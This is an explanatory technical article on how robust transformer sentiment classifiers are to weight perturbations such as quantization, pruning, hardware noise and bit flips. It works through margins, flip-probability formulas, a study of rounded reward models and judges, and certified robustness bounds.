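# Robustness of pretrained transformer language models to weight perturbation in text classification

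## What a weight perturbation is and how a sentiment classifier reaches a label

A sentiment classifier is a program that reads a text, such as a film review, and labels it, usually as positive or negative. Many classifiers build on a pretrained transformer, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. The network's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often a hundred million or more, that it combines with its input at every step. A weight perturbation is any change to those numbers, either as stored or as the hardware effectively applies them, while the input text stays the same. A classifier is robust to a perturbation to the extent that its labels do not change.

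People routinely change the weights of working classifiers, mostly to make them smaller or cheaper to run. For *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for copies of Laya, a classifier with 421 million parameters. They found at least nine copies with weights rounded to eight bits, but no evaluation of whether those copies still gave the same answers as Laya. In such comparisons, the unchanged network is the reference model and the altered copy is the perturbed model. A flip is an input that the two models label differently.

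### From a sentence to a label

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network that most of the classifiers discussed here follow. Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* prints the intermediate numbers for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after training on film-review sentences. One of the tutorial's inputs is "I hate this so much!"

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT). "Hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark becomes 999. The tokenizer also adds a special marker at the start and another at the end, so the six tokens become eight. This step uses no weights, so a weight perturbation cannot affect it.

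The embedding layer then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for which sentence of a pair the token belongs to.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, the standard-size model, has twelve. Each layer begins with attention, which multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's vector, so the vector for "this" can pick up information from "hate". Each layer of BERT-base runs twelve of these comparisons in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their results. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately. One matrix widens the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function transforms it, and another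 matrix narrows it back to 768.

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector of the start marker, which serves as a summary because attention has mixed information from the whole sentence into it. BERT passes this vector through one more small layer, the pooler, which *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes as a fully connected layer followed by a tanh function. A linear output layer then multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix with one row per label.

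The classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each label. For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive. The classifier reports the label with the larger logit.

The margin is the logit of the reference model's chosen label minus the logit of the best other label, here 4.17 + 3.35 = 7.52. With two labels, the probability of the chosen label is 1 / (1 + e^−m), where *m* is the margin. The tutorial's other sentence, "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life", has a margin of 3.17 and a probability of 0.96. Although 0.96 and 0.9995 are close, a perturbation must shift the logits more than twice as far to overturn the label with probability 0.9995.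 In the Hugging Face dataset *sst2 with predictions*, the real review fragment "contains no wit, only labored gags" has a probability of 0.99975 for the negative label, which corresponds to a margin of about 8.3.

A two-label classifier flips when the weight change pushes this difference, the margin, below zero, so inputs with small margins are more likely to flip. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) gives evidence from a decision model, a classifier that chooses among options named in its input. Questions on which the reference model's top probability was below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test set but accounted for between 86% and 100% of the flips caused by four kinds of rounding. For two labels, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a margin of 0.85.

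Almost none of the weights act directly on the logits. With two labels, BERT-base's output layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights out of 110 million. The attention and feed-forward matrices hold about 7.1 million per layer, or 85 million in all, and most of the rest are in the embedding table. When a perturbation is spread over the whole network, almost all of the changed weights therefore affect the logits only through later layers.

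### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

BERT's weights come from two rounds of training. The first, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without sentiment labels. The training program selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and adjusted the weights so that the network could predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. It also trained the network to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.

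Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a particular task. The developer attaches a new output layer with random starting weights and trains the whole network on labeled examples. Devlin and colleagues used three passes over the data with small learning rates, and reported scores of 93.5% for BERT-base and 94.9% for BERT-large on the test sentences of SST-2, the film-review dataset described below. Fine-tuning may change every weight, but its effects vary by layer. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) compared the internal vectors of three transformers before and after fine-tuning and found larger changes in the later layers than in the early ones.

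Fine-tuning is also partly random. The starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples differ from run to run, and Zhang and colleagues note that on small datasets these differences alone can produce very different classifiers. The reference model in a perturbation test has to be one particular fine-tuned copy, because separately trained copies of BERT disagree on some SST-2 inputs even before their weights are perturbed.

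A generative language model can also classify a review without a new output layer. The user puts the review in a prompt, and the model outputs a word as the label. The dataset *seq2seq sst2* puts film-review sentences in this format, with a short task prefix before each sentence and "positive" or "negative" as the target. The model assigns a logit to every entry in its vocabulary, so the user can define a margin as before, using the logits of the two label words. If the model generates text freely, a perturbation can also cause it to output something that is neither label.

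Prompting adds a source of variation unrelated to the weights. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research on this, including an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instruction changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. A test of weight changes on a prompted model should keep the prompt fixed. Laya is intermediate between the two designs. It reads a text, a question and a set of named options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass.

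### Changing the weights and changing the text

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, write a perturbation as θ̃ = θ + Δθ, where θ is all the original weights, Δθ is the change and θ̃ is the result. The same Δθ applies to every text the classifier reads. In their simulations of analog chips, they drew one set of errors and kept it for a whole benchmark run, because a chip with badly programmed cells has the same bad cells for every input. Each random draw therefore produces a different perturbed model, even at the same noise level, and may flip the labels of different texts.

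Most research on the robustness of text classifiers changes the text and keeps the weights θ fixed. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, simulated typing errors and other everyday noise, and the accuracy of their BERT sentiment classifier fell from 92.2% to 75.6% after random character deletions. Neerudu and colleagues found a milder loss on SST-2, where BERT kept 84% of its original accuracy when they changed characters and 92% when they dropped nouns. Research on text changes and research on weight changes share some terms. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, use "sensitivity" for the chance that a function's output changes when one bit of its input changes and its weights stay fixed.

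These results do not apply to weight changes. Unlike a typo, which affects one text, a changed weight can affect all of them. Editing a text can also change its correct label, for example by deleting "not", and Moradi and Samwald had to check for such cases. A weight perturbation leaves the text and its correct label unchanged, so every change in the predicted label is due to the change in the model.

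### Where weight changes come from

In practice weights change for several reasons:

- Rounding, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits by moving it to the nearest of a small set of values.
- Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers.
- Analog hardware multiplies inside the memory array itself, where, as Feng and colleagues explain, imprecise programming, drift and read noise make the effective weights differ from the intended ones.
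- Memory faults flip individual bits, and one flipped bit can turn a small stored weight into an enormous one.
- Deliberate edits overwrite selected weights, whether the editor is an engineer, an attacker or a researcher.
- Further training moves many weights at once and can magnify tiny differences: in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a change of 10⁻⁵ to a generative model's weights at a sensitive point altered 35.7% of its top predictions 200 training steps later.

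Random noise is independent of the text and the task, and its many small errors may partly cancel. A worst-case change comes from a search for the change that does the most damage. Research on text edits makes the same distinction. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares token substitutions chosen with the model's gradients against random substitutions at the same positions. Moradi and Samwald regard adversarial edits as worst cases that seldom occur in ordinary use.

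Several real weight changes fall between random noise and deliberate attacks. Rounding follows a fixed rule, so its errors are neither random nor targeted. Pruning often removes the smallest weights because this is expected to do little harm. *BERT Busters* (2021) instead disabled dimensions with unusual normalization weights, which rescale and shift each layer's output. In the chosen dimensions, these weights lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. A classifier that withstands random noise may still fail when weights are selected this way, so a test with random noise is weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

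### Absolute and relative size

The effect of adding noise of 0.01 to a network's weights depends on how large the weights are. Feng and colleagues use a formula that covers both absolute and relative noise. The error on a weight *w* is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *k*|*w*| + *b*. If *k* is zero, the noise has the same standard deviation, *b*, for every weight. If *b* is zero, the noise is relative, and *k* = 0.1 means that a typical error is 10% of the weight's size. Relative noise leaves zeros at zero and moves large weights the most. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) also uses relative noise, multiplying each affected weight by 1 + ε, in a model that names objects in pictures.

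The relative size of absolute noise is its standard deviation divided by the typical weight in the layer, measured as the root mean square of the layer's weights. In *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure*, Daras, Gkalitsiou and colleagues (2022) added absolute noise of up to 0.09 to the attention weights of GPT-2, a generative transformer they had fine-tuned as a classifier. They report that the squared weights of one attention layer sum to about 70,568 after training on SST-2. If that layer has the usual four matrices of 768 by 768, or 2.36 million weights, the typical weight is about 0.17. Noise of 0.01 is then 6% of the typical weight, and the maximum of 0.09 is roughly half of it.

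According to Zhang and colleagues, BERT's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 before pretraining, and noise of 0.01 is 50% of that. Because training changes the weights, a tester should measure them in the layers of the actual model.

A single typical value describes the weights in a BERT layer fairly well. *GOBO* (2020) separates each layer's weights into a bell-shaped group and a set of outliers, which usually make up less than 0.1% of the weights. Absolute noise that is serious for the main group may be trivial for an outlier, while relative noise changes every weight in proportion to its size.

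The damage also depends on which weights receive the noise. Feng and colleagues perturbed the linear layers but left the embeddings and the output layer unchanged, whereas Daras and colleagues perturbed only the attention weights. The same relative noise level therefore represents different amounts of damage in studies that perturb different weights.

### The datasets and their class balance

SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) lists 67,349 training examples and 872 validation sentences. Most of the training examples are phrases cut from longer sentences, since the label counts Potts (2022) published for a Stanford course include only 6,920 full training sentences labeled positive or negative. The validation set has 444 positive and 428 negative sentences,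 so each sentence accounts for 0.11 percentage points of accuracy, and a model that always answers "positive" scores 50.9%.

Stanford's IMDB dataset has 25,000 full film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half positive and half negative. Its *data description* defines a negative review as one rated 4 out of 10 or lower and a positive review as one rated 7 or higher, and excludes reviews rated in between. A classifier probably has smaller margins on these lukewarm reviews, so a test on IMDB may understate how many labels would flip on ordinary customer reviews.

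Like SST-2, the other datasets belong to GLUE, a collection of English language tasks assembled by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). Several of these other datasets are unbalanced, which changes the score of a model that always gives the same label.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Evaluation examples | Score for always giving one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 872 | 50.9% (positive) or 49.1% (negative) |
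| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | 25,000 | 50% |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 408 | 68% (yes) or 32% (no) |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | about 40,000 | 37% (yes) or 63% (no) |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 5,463 | about 50% |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 277 | about 53% or 47% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | about 9,800 | about one third |
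| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | about 1,040 | 0 (Matthews correlation) |

CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for uninformed guessing. Researchers often score MRPC by F1, which combines the share of true paraphrases that the classifier finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. A model that ignores its input and always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of about 81%, according to Zhang and colleagues.

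Heavily damaged networks do seem to give every input the same label. When Daras and colleagues randomly deleted 40% of the attention weights in their English-only GPT-2 classifiers, accuracy was 63.2% on QQP and 31.6% on MRPC, and deleting 45% changed neither figure. Both figures match the share of "no" answers in their datasets, so each network was most likely answering "no" to every pair. If so, the QQP score is not evidence of remaining skill, even though it is above 50%, and the MRPC score is low only because few of its pairs are labeled "no". Counting how often each damaged network gives each label would settle this.

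## Why a small change in weights can flip a label

Most weight changes are small enough that they flip only some of a classifier's labels. We can estimate which labels will flip, and how many, by treating the margin as a linear function of the weights. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

### How far the margin moves

For a given text, every weight has a slope: the rate at which the margin rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient of the margin, *g*, is the list of all these slopes. If a perturbation changes weight number *i* by Δθᵢ, the margin shifts by about

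Δm ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + … + gₙΔθₙ

and the label flips if *m* + Δm falls below zero. Training software already computes gradients of this kind. For one text, a single backward pass through BERT-base gives all 110 million slopes.

The signs of the terms matter a great deal. Suppose each weight may change by at most ε. The worst possible change moves every weight by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so that all the terms add up and the margin falls by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Random errors partly cancel instead. If they are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, the shift also has mean zero, and its standard deviation is

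σ = s √(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

If all the slopes have the same magnitude, the worst-case shift for ε = *s* is √n times σ, or about 10,500 times σ for 110 million weights. Unequal slopes make this factor smaller, but it usually remains large. This is why a network can withstand random noise when a targeted change of the same size would ruin it.

The same formula covers noise that depends on the size of the weight. For the mixed noise described earlier, each slope *gᵢ* is multiplied by its weight's noise standard deviation, *k*|*wᵢ*| + *b*, before squaring, so σ² is the sum of *gᵢ*²(*k*|*wᵢ*| + *b*)². A weight contributes a lot to σ only if it has both a steep slope and a large error.

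### The chance that one text flips

If the errors are normally distributed, so is the shift in the margin. Other kinds of error give nearly the same result as long as many weights contribute and no few of them dominate. The label flips when the shift is below −*m*, and the probability of that is

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A text with a margin of zero flips in half of all random draws. The figure falls to 16% for a margin of one σ, 2.3% for two and 0.13% for three. If σ were 1, the Hugging Face example with a margin of 3.17 would flip about once in 1,300 draws, and "I hate this so much!", with a margin of 7.52, would practically never flip.

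The flip probability depends only on the ratio of *m* to σ. Doubling the output layer's weights and the noise on them doubles every logit, which raises a probability of 0.96 to 0.998. It also doubles both the margin and σ, so the flip probability stays the same. A classifier with high output probabilities is therefore not necessarily robust.

### The flip rate over a dataset

The expected flip rate is the average of Φ(−m/σ) over all the texts, and a shortcut gives nearly the same number. Consider a shift of size *d* toward the boundary. It flips the texts with margins between zero and *d*. If margins are spread evenly near zero, with density ρ(0), the share of such texts is ρ(0) × *d*. Only about half of all shifts go toward the boundary, so

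flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (mean absolute shift) / 2.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) derives this formula for generative models, where the predicted flip rates were within about 10% of the measured rates. The formula assumes that shifts are as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, independent of the margin, and small compared with the spread of margins. If the shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean absolute shift is 0.80σ and the flip rate is about 0.4 × ρ(0) × σ.

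For example, suppose that 20 of the 872 SST-2 validation sentences have margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a density of 40 sentences per unit of margin. Noise with a σ of 0.2 shifts margins by a mean absolute amount of 0.16, so about 40 × 0.16 / 2 = 3.2 sentences would flip, or 0.37% of the set. The margins of the other 852 sentences hardly affect this count at this noise level. Doubling the noise would double the number of flips.

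These are averages over many random draws. Texts with similar wording probably have similar gradients, so within one perturbed model their margins tend to rise or fall together. The number of flips can therefore vary more between draws than it would if each text flipped independently.

### A worked example in the output layer

The straight-line formula is exact in the output layer because each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the summary vector. In an illustrative example, the summary vector has 768 entries, each 0.5 or −0.5, and the classifier labels the text negative with a margin of 3. The tanh in BERT's pooler keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so 0.5 is a plausible size.

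The margin is the negative row of weights times the summary vector, minus the positive row times the same vector. Raising a weight in the negative row by one unit therefore adds the matching entry of the vector to the margin, and raising a weight in the positive row subtracts it. Every entry has size 0.5, so raising any of the 1,536 weights by one unit moves the margin up or down by 0.5.

If every weight changes by ε in the worst direction, the margin falls by 1,536 × 0.5 × ε = 768ε. A fairly confident decision, with a margin of 3, therefore reaches the boundary when ε = 0.0039, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of BERT's weights before pretraining (0.02).

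Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0039 has a far smaller effect. Here σ = 0.0039 × √1,536 × 0.5, or about 0.08, so a text with a margin of 3 is 39 standard deviations from the boundary and will not flip. A text with a margin of 0.1 is only 1.3 standard deviations from the boundary and flips about one time in ten. The text with a margin of 3 would flip that often only if the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is about 30 times larger.

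If rounding moves each output weight by at most 0.0039 and the errors are evenly spread over that range, their standard deviation is 0.0023, which puts rounding at a σ of about 0.04 on the same scale. The same limit on each error also allows the worst case, but errors unrelated to the text are very unlikely to line up that way.

The length of a weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) does not predict its effect either. The worst-case change in this example has a length of 0.153. The random noise has almost exactly the same length on average and differs only in direction.

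### The smallest change that flips a label

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest weight change in a single layer that produces a chosen set of logits. For one text, the length of this weight change is the length of the required change in the layer's output divided by the length of the layer's input vector. In the output-layer example, the smallest output change that closes a margin of 3 lowers one logit by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5, and has length 2.12. The summary vector has length 13.86, so the weight change has length 2.12 / 13.86 = 0.153, as before. A text with a longer input vector needs a smaller weight change for the same change in output, because the weights are multiplied by larger numbers.

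Applying the same formula to an earlier layer requires knowing what change in that layer's output would produce the desired logits. Evans and Tanner find this change by working backward through the later layers, which is possible only if those layers can be inverted near the current values. They tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The theoretical minimum weight change was 0.421 for the first layer, 0.198 for the second and about 0.105 for each of the last two. They then trained one layer at a time to change a point's class while penalizing large weight changes. No change below the minimum flipped a label, and the smallest successful changes were close to it. In the fourth layer, the smallest was 0.110, compared with a minimum of 0.104.

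Transformers do not satisfy the invertibility condition, so for Phi-2, a generative language model, Evans and Tanner replaced the exact inverse with local slopes, as in the first-order account. They estimated that later layers, such as layer 30, need smaller weight changes than early layers to alter an output, which agreed with what they saw when they compressed the model. They describe the estimate as a tool for sensitivity analysis, because slopes at one point may not hold for weights further away.

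### A test on reward models

No sentiment study discussed here tests the flip-probability formula directly. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tests it on reward models, which give a single score to an answer to a question. Developers use these scores to decide which of two answers is better. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a flip occurs when the rounded model gives the other answer the higher score.

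Researchers rounded the weights of eight reward models from 16 bits to 4. The models came from two families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was rounded with up to four methods, for a total of 30 combinations of model and method. On the main test set, RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of answers, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped. These flips were often not visible in the accuracy. In one model with a billion parameters, 119 decisions changed, but 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

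For each combination, Shewale and colleagues measured σ as the standard deviation of the margin shifts across all comparisons. This differs slightly from the σ derived above, which describes one text over many random draws. Rounding produces only one perturbed model, so they had to use the comparisons in place of random draws.

Across the combinations, between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred where the original margin was less than 2σ. The formula implies about 98% if margins are evenly spread near zero, and most combinations were close to that. The two lowest figures, both 88.9%, came from GPTQ, which uses sample texts to choose the rounding.

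The share of decisions within 2σ of zero also explains why small models were more fragile. With NF4, a rounding method whose levels are spaced to suit bell-shaped weights, this share fell from 24.9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio of σ to the spread of the margins fell from 0.34 to 0.10, so the larger model's decisions were further from the boundary relative to its noise.

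The formula predicted the number of flips less accurately. Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations, and in some it was more than double the observed rate. They then tested three language models that act as judges. Each judge reads both answers and outputs "A" or "B", and the margin is the difference between the logits of those two letters. For the judges, some predictions were too high and others too low. The table gives four of the held-out results for reward models and all six results for judges. INT4-RTN rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels.

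| Model | Rounding | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.6 billion parameters | NF4 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward model, 0.6 billion parameters | INT4-RTN | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | NF4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | INT4-RTN | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | INT4-RTN | 6.8% | 6.4% |
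| Judge, Mistral-7B | NF4 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Judge, Mistral-7B | INT4-RTN | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-3B | INT4-RTN | 23.6% | 37.6% |

Shewale and colleagues do not explain the overestimate for reward models. The shape of the noise may account for part of it. In the 16 combinations for which they give figures, large shifts were more common than in a normal distribution, even after they allowed for a general shrinking of the margins. A few large shifts raise σ without causing many flips. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap, since the Laplace distribution, a typical heavy-tailed curve, would produce only 11% fewer flips than a normal distribution with the same σ.

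The failure on the smallest judge matters more for sentiment analysis, because a prompted sentiment classifier also compares the logits of two words. Some of the judges' flips occurred at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normally distributed noise would cause almost none. A shift shared by all comparisons could contribute, because σ is a standard deviation and doesn't include the average shift. The Qwen2.5-7B judge had an average shift of 0.8σ to 0.9σ on a separate set of mathematics answers, but the source doesn't report the average shift for the 3B judge.

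A shared shift may be more of a problem for sentiment classifiers than for reward models. A reward model scores both answers with the same weights, so an error that raises every score by the same amount cancels when the scores are subtracted. A sentiment classifier compares two different logits, so an error that lowers the positive logit for every review does not cancel. If the error lowered that logit by 0.3, reviews labeled positive with margins below 0.3 would flip to negative, and no negative review would flip. With a shared shift *b*, the flip probability becomes Φ(−(m + b)/σ), where *b* is negative for texts whose margin the shift reduces and positive for the others. Counting flips separately for each original label reveals such a shift.

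Even where the predicted number of flips was wrong, the margin still predicted well which decisions would flip. When a RewardBench comparison that flipped was paired with one that did not, the flipped comparison had the smaller original margin in about 93% of pairs. The formula gives the same ranking as the margin alone because it divides every margin by the same σ.

Counting flips on a sample predicted the flip rate better than the formula did when the new data came from the same benchmark. With 200 sample comparisons, the observed rate was within 0.99 percentage points, on average, of the rate on the remaining RewardBench pairs, against 2.35 for the formula. The formula did better when Shewale and colleagues applied estimates from RewardBench to the mathematics answers, where margins were wider. Its average error was 0.59 points, against 3.40 for the RewardBench flip rate. A curve fitted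 to flips as a function of the margin transferred about as well, so the benefit comes from using the new margins and not from the normal distribution. This suggests that someone who tests a sentiment classifier on film reviews and deploys it on customer complaints should at least compare the margins on the two kinds of text.

Close decisions are also more likely to be wrong before the weights change. Among comparisons within 2σ of zero, INT4-RTN flipped 30.7% of the smallest reward model's wrong decisions and 16.1% of its right ones. Because right decisions were much more common, 332 decisions became wrong and only 137 became right. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents with rounded weights mostly repeat mistakes the original agents already made, which fits the same reasoning.

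### What the linear account leaves out

The gradient already covers the route from an early weight to the logits, because the backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the layers in between. It omits what happens when several changes act on each other. Suppose two successive layers multiply by matrices A and B, and a perturbation adds errors E and F to them. The result is

(B + F)(A + E) = BA + BE + FA + FE.

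The linear account includes the two middle terms and drops FE. The dropped term is negligible, about 0.01% of the original product, if each error is 1% of its matrix, but it grows to about 9% if each error is 30%. A network with twelve layers has many such terms.

More generally, the margin is a nonlinear function of the weights. Its curvature adds a term that grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise doubles the linear shift and quadruples this term. For independent, zero-mean errors of standard deviation *s*, the term's mean is *s*²/2 times the sum of the margin's second derivatives, so random noise can lower margins on average. Partly for this reason, some training methods are designed to find flat minima, which are regions of low curvature.

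Rounding shrank margins in the reward-model study. With INT4-RTN, the smallest model's margins on the mathematics answers fell by 0.41 for each unit of original margin, while the largest model's fell by 0.03. Curvature could produce this, but so could rounding errors that happen to scale down the last layers. Shrinking a margin doesn't flip the label by itself, since a margin of 3 that becomes 1.8 is still positive, but smaller additional errors can then flip it.

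Attention weights do not change linearly with the scores because they are computed with a softmax. If a token divides its attention between two others whose scores differ by 5, the softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.993, where the slope is nearly flat. If a perturbation removed the whole difference, a linear estimate from that slope would put the new weight at 0.96, but the true value is 0.5. An attention weight close to 1 can therefore change much more than its gradient suggests when the noise is large enough. The scores are also products of queries and keys, which both come from perturbed matrices, so their errors multiply each other.

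Normalization can reduce or magnify the error caused by a weight perturbation. BERT normalizes each token's vector twice per layer, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. If a perturbation doubles all the entries of a vector before this step, the division removes the doubling. Normalization also limits the size of the output, so the effect of a very large error is less than proportional to its size. But if the entries are nearly equal, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in them.

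For these reasons, the linear account is most reliable when few labels flip. In Felicio's tests on generative models, rounding weights to 2 bits changed between 94% and 100% of the models' decisions, far outside the range where a first-order estimate is useful. With two labels, the flip probability predicted by the formula never exceeds one half, and it approaches one half for every text as the noise grows. By contrast, a network that has collapsed to a single output, such as "negative", flips every positive label and no negative one. On a balanced dataset, both patterns give a flip rate of 50%.

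### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proven guarantee that the label of one text cannot flip as long as no weight changes by more than ε. The guarantee involves no approximation. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compute such bounds for fully connected networks without attention that use ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero.

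Finding the largest safe ε exactly would take too long, so Weng and colleagues look for a smaller value that they can prove is safe. They choose an ε and work out the range of values each unit in the changed layer could take. Within that range, they bound the ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. They carry these lines through the later layers to find the lowest possible logit for the correct label and the highest for each other label. If the correct label's logit is still the highest, ε is safe, and they try a larger one.

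They tested the method on image classifiers with up to ten layers. The table shows the results for a ten-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. The last column gives the largest change to any weight in an attack that altered the labels of chosen images.

| Changed layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change in a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
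| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

The certified change shrinks about 4,000-fold over four layers, while the successful attack shrinks by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they explain that the enclosing lines become looser with each layer they pass through. This looseness probably causes most of the decline in the certified change. The attack also had to preserve the labels of other images, so it was not the smallest change that could flip a label, and the true limit lies between the two columns. Evans and Tanner found the opposite order in their five-layer network, where the first layer needed the largest change. They measured the total length of the change rather than its largest single entry, and they used a different network, so neither result shows which layers of a BERT classifier are most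 sensitive.

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the drop in margin that is simple enough to calculate by hand. It applies to feed-forward networks whose activation functions never decrease, never give a negative output and never magnify the difference between two inputs, such as ReLU. If only the output layer's weights change, each by at most ε, the margin falls by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs. In the output-layer example, the bound is 2 × 0.0039 × 384 ≈ 3, which matches the worst case found above.

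For a change in an earlier layer, the bound on the shift is a product of several factors:

- ε, the largest change to any weight in that layer
- the sum of the absolute entries in the layer's input
- for each layer between the changed one and the output, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix
- the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels' rows in the output layer.

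The row sums make the bound loose in a deep network. In a 768 by 768 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, each row's absolute weights sum to about 12. Each such layer therefore multiplies the bound by about 12, and eleven of them multiply it by roughly 10¹². A typical vector passing through the same matrix shrinks to about 0.55 times its length, because positive and negative terms cancel. The bound would be accurate only if the error leaving each layer matched the signs of a whole row of weights in the next, all the way to the output.

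*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) gives a generic argument that replaces the original layers with rounded ones one at a time and adds up the resulting changes in the logits. To bound each change, it multiplies that layer's error by the Lipschitz constants of all the later layers. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The total is a valid upper limit, but like the bound in *Formalizing Generalization*, it contains a product over layers.

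Transformers add a further difficulty because standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture so that a constant exists and limited the size of the weights during training. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, their generative model of 145 million parameters, somewhat larger than BERT-base, correctly predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, it needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

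This bound concerns changes in the input, but it also applies to weights, since an error in one layer's weights changes the input to the next layer. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to rule anything out. The values inside the network stayed small in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is so large because it is calculated by multiplying worst cases, so its size is not evidence that the network is fragile.

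Local slopes give much tighter figures. Evans and Tanner also prove that, for any architecture, a flip requires a weight change at least as long as the margin divided by the product of √2 and the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights. In the output-layer example, this limit is again 0.153. For Phi-2, they used both the limit and their gradient estimate to assess how far they could reduce the rank of certain weight matrices, from a full rank of 2,560, before an output changed. The gradient estimate allowed a rank of about 1,900 and the limit about 2,100, so the limit was only slightly more cautious. In their experiments, however, they estimate the Lipschitz constant from slopes at the current weights. This avoids the product over layers, but the result is guaranteed only if the slopes do not become steeper as the weights move.

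More recent certificates cover only the output layer, so they need not account for the network's depth. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses the margins on a fixed set of texts to find output weights that can be set to zero or have their signs reversed, in any combination, without changing a prediction on those texts. In the output-layer example, setting a weight of 0.02 to zero shifts the margin by at most 0.01, so with a margin of 3, up to 299 such deletions are safe whichever weights they affect. For new texts, the paper uses a separate sample to put an upper bound on the probability that one of the permitted changes alters a prediction.

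They also explain why a tester cannot certify an ordinary network by checking each layer separately. Changing one layer alters the inputs to later layers, so checks made with the original inputs no longer apply. They identify one exception, a network that sends each input to a single specialized part, provided that the routing stays fixed and the result depends on no other specialized part. BERT is not built this way, and almost all of its weights lie outside the output layer. For changes to those weights in a BERT sentiment classifier, none of these methods gives a guarantee that is both proven and large enough to be useful, so a tester has to perturb the weights and count the flipped labels.

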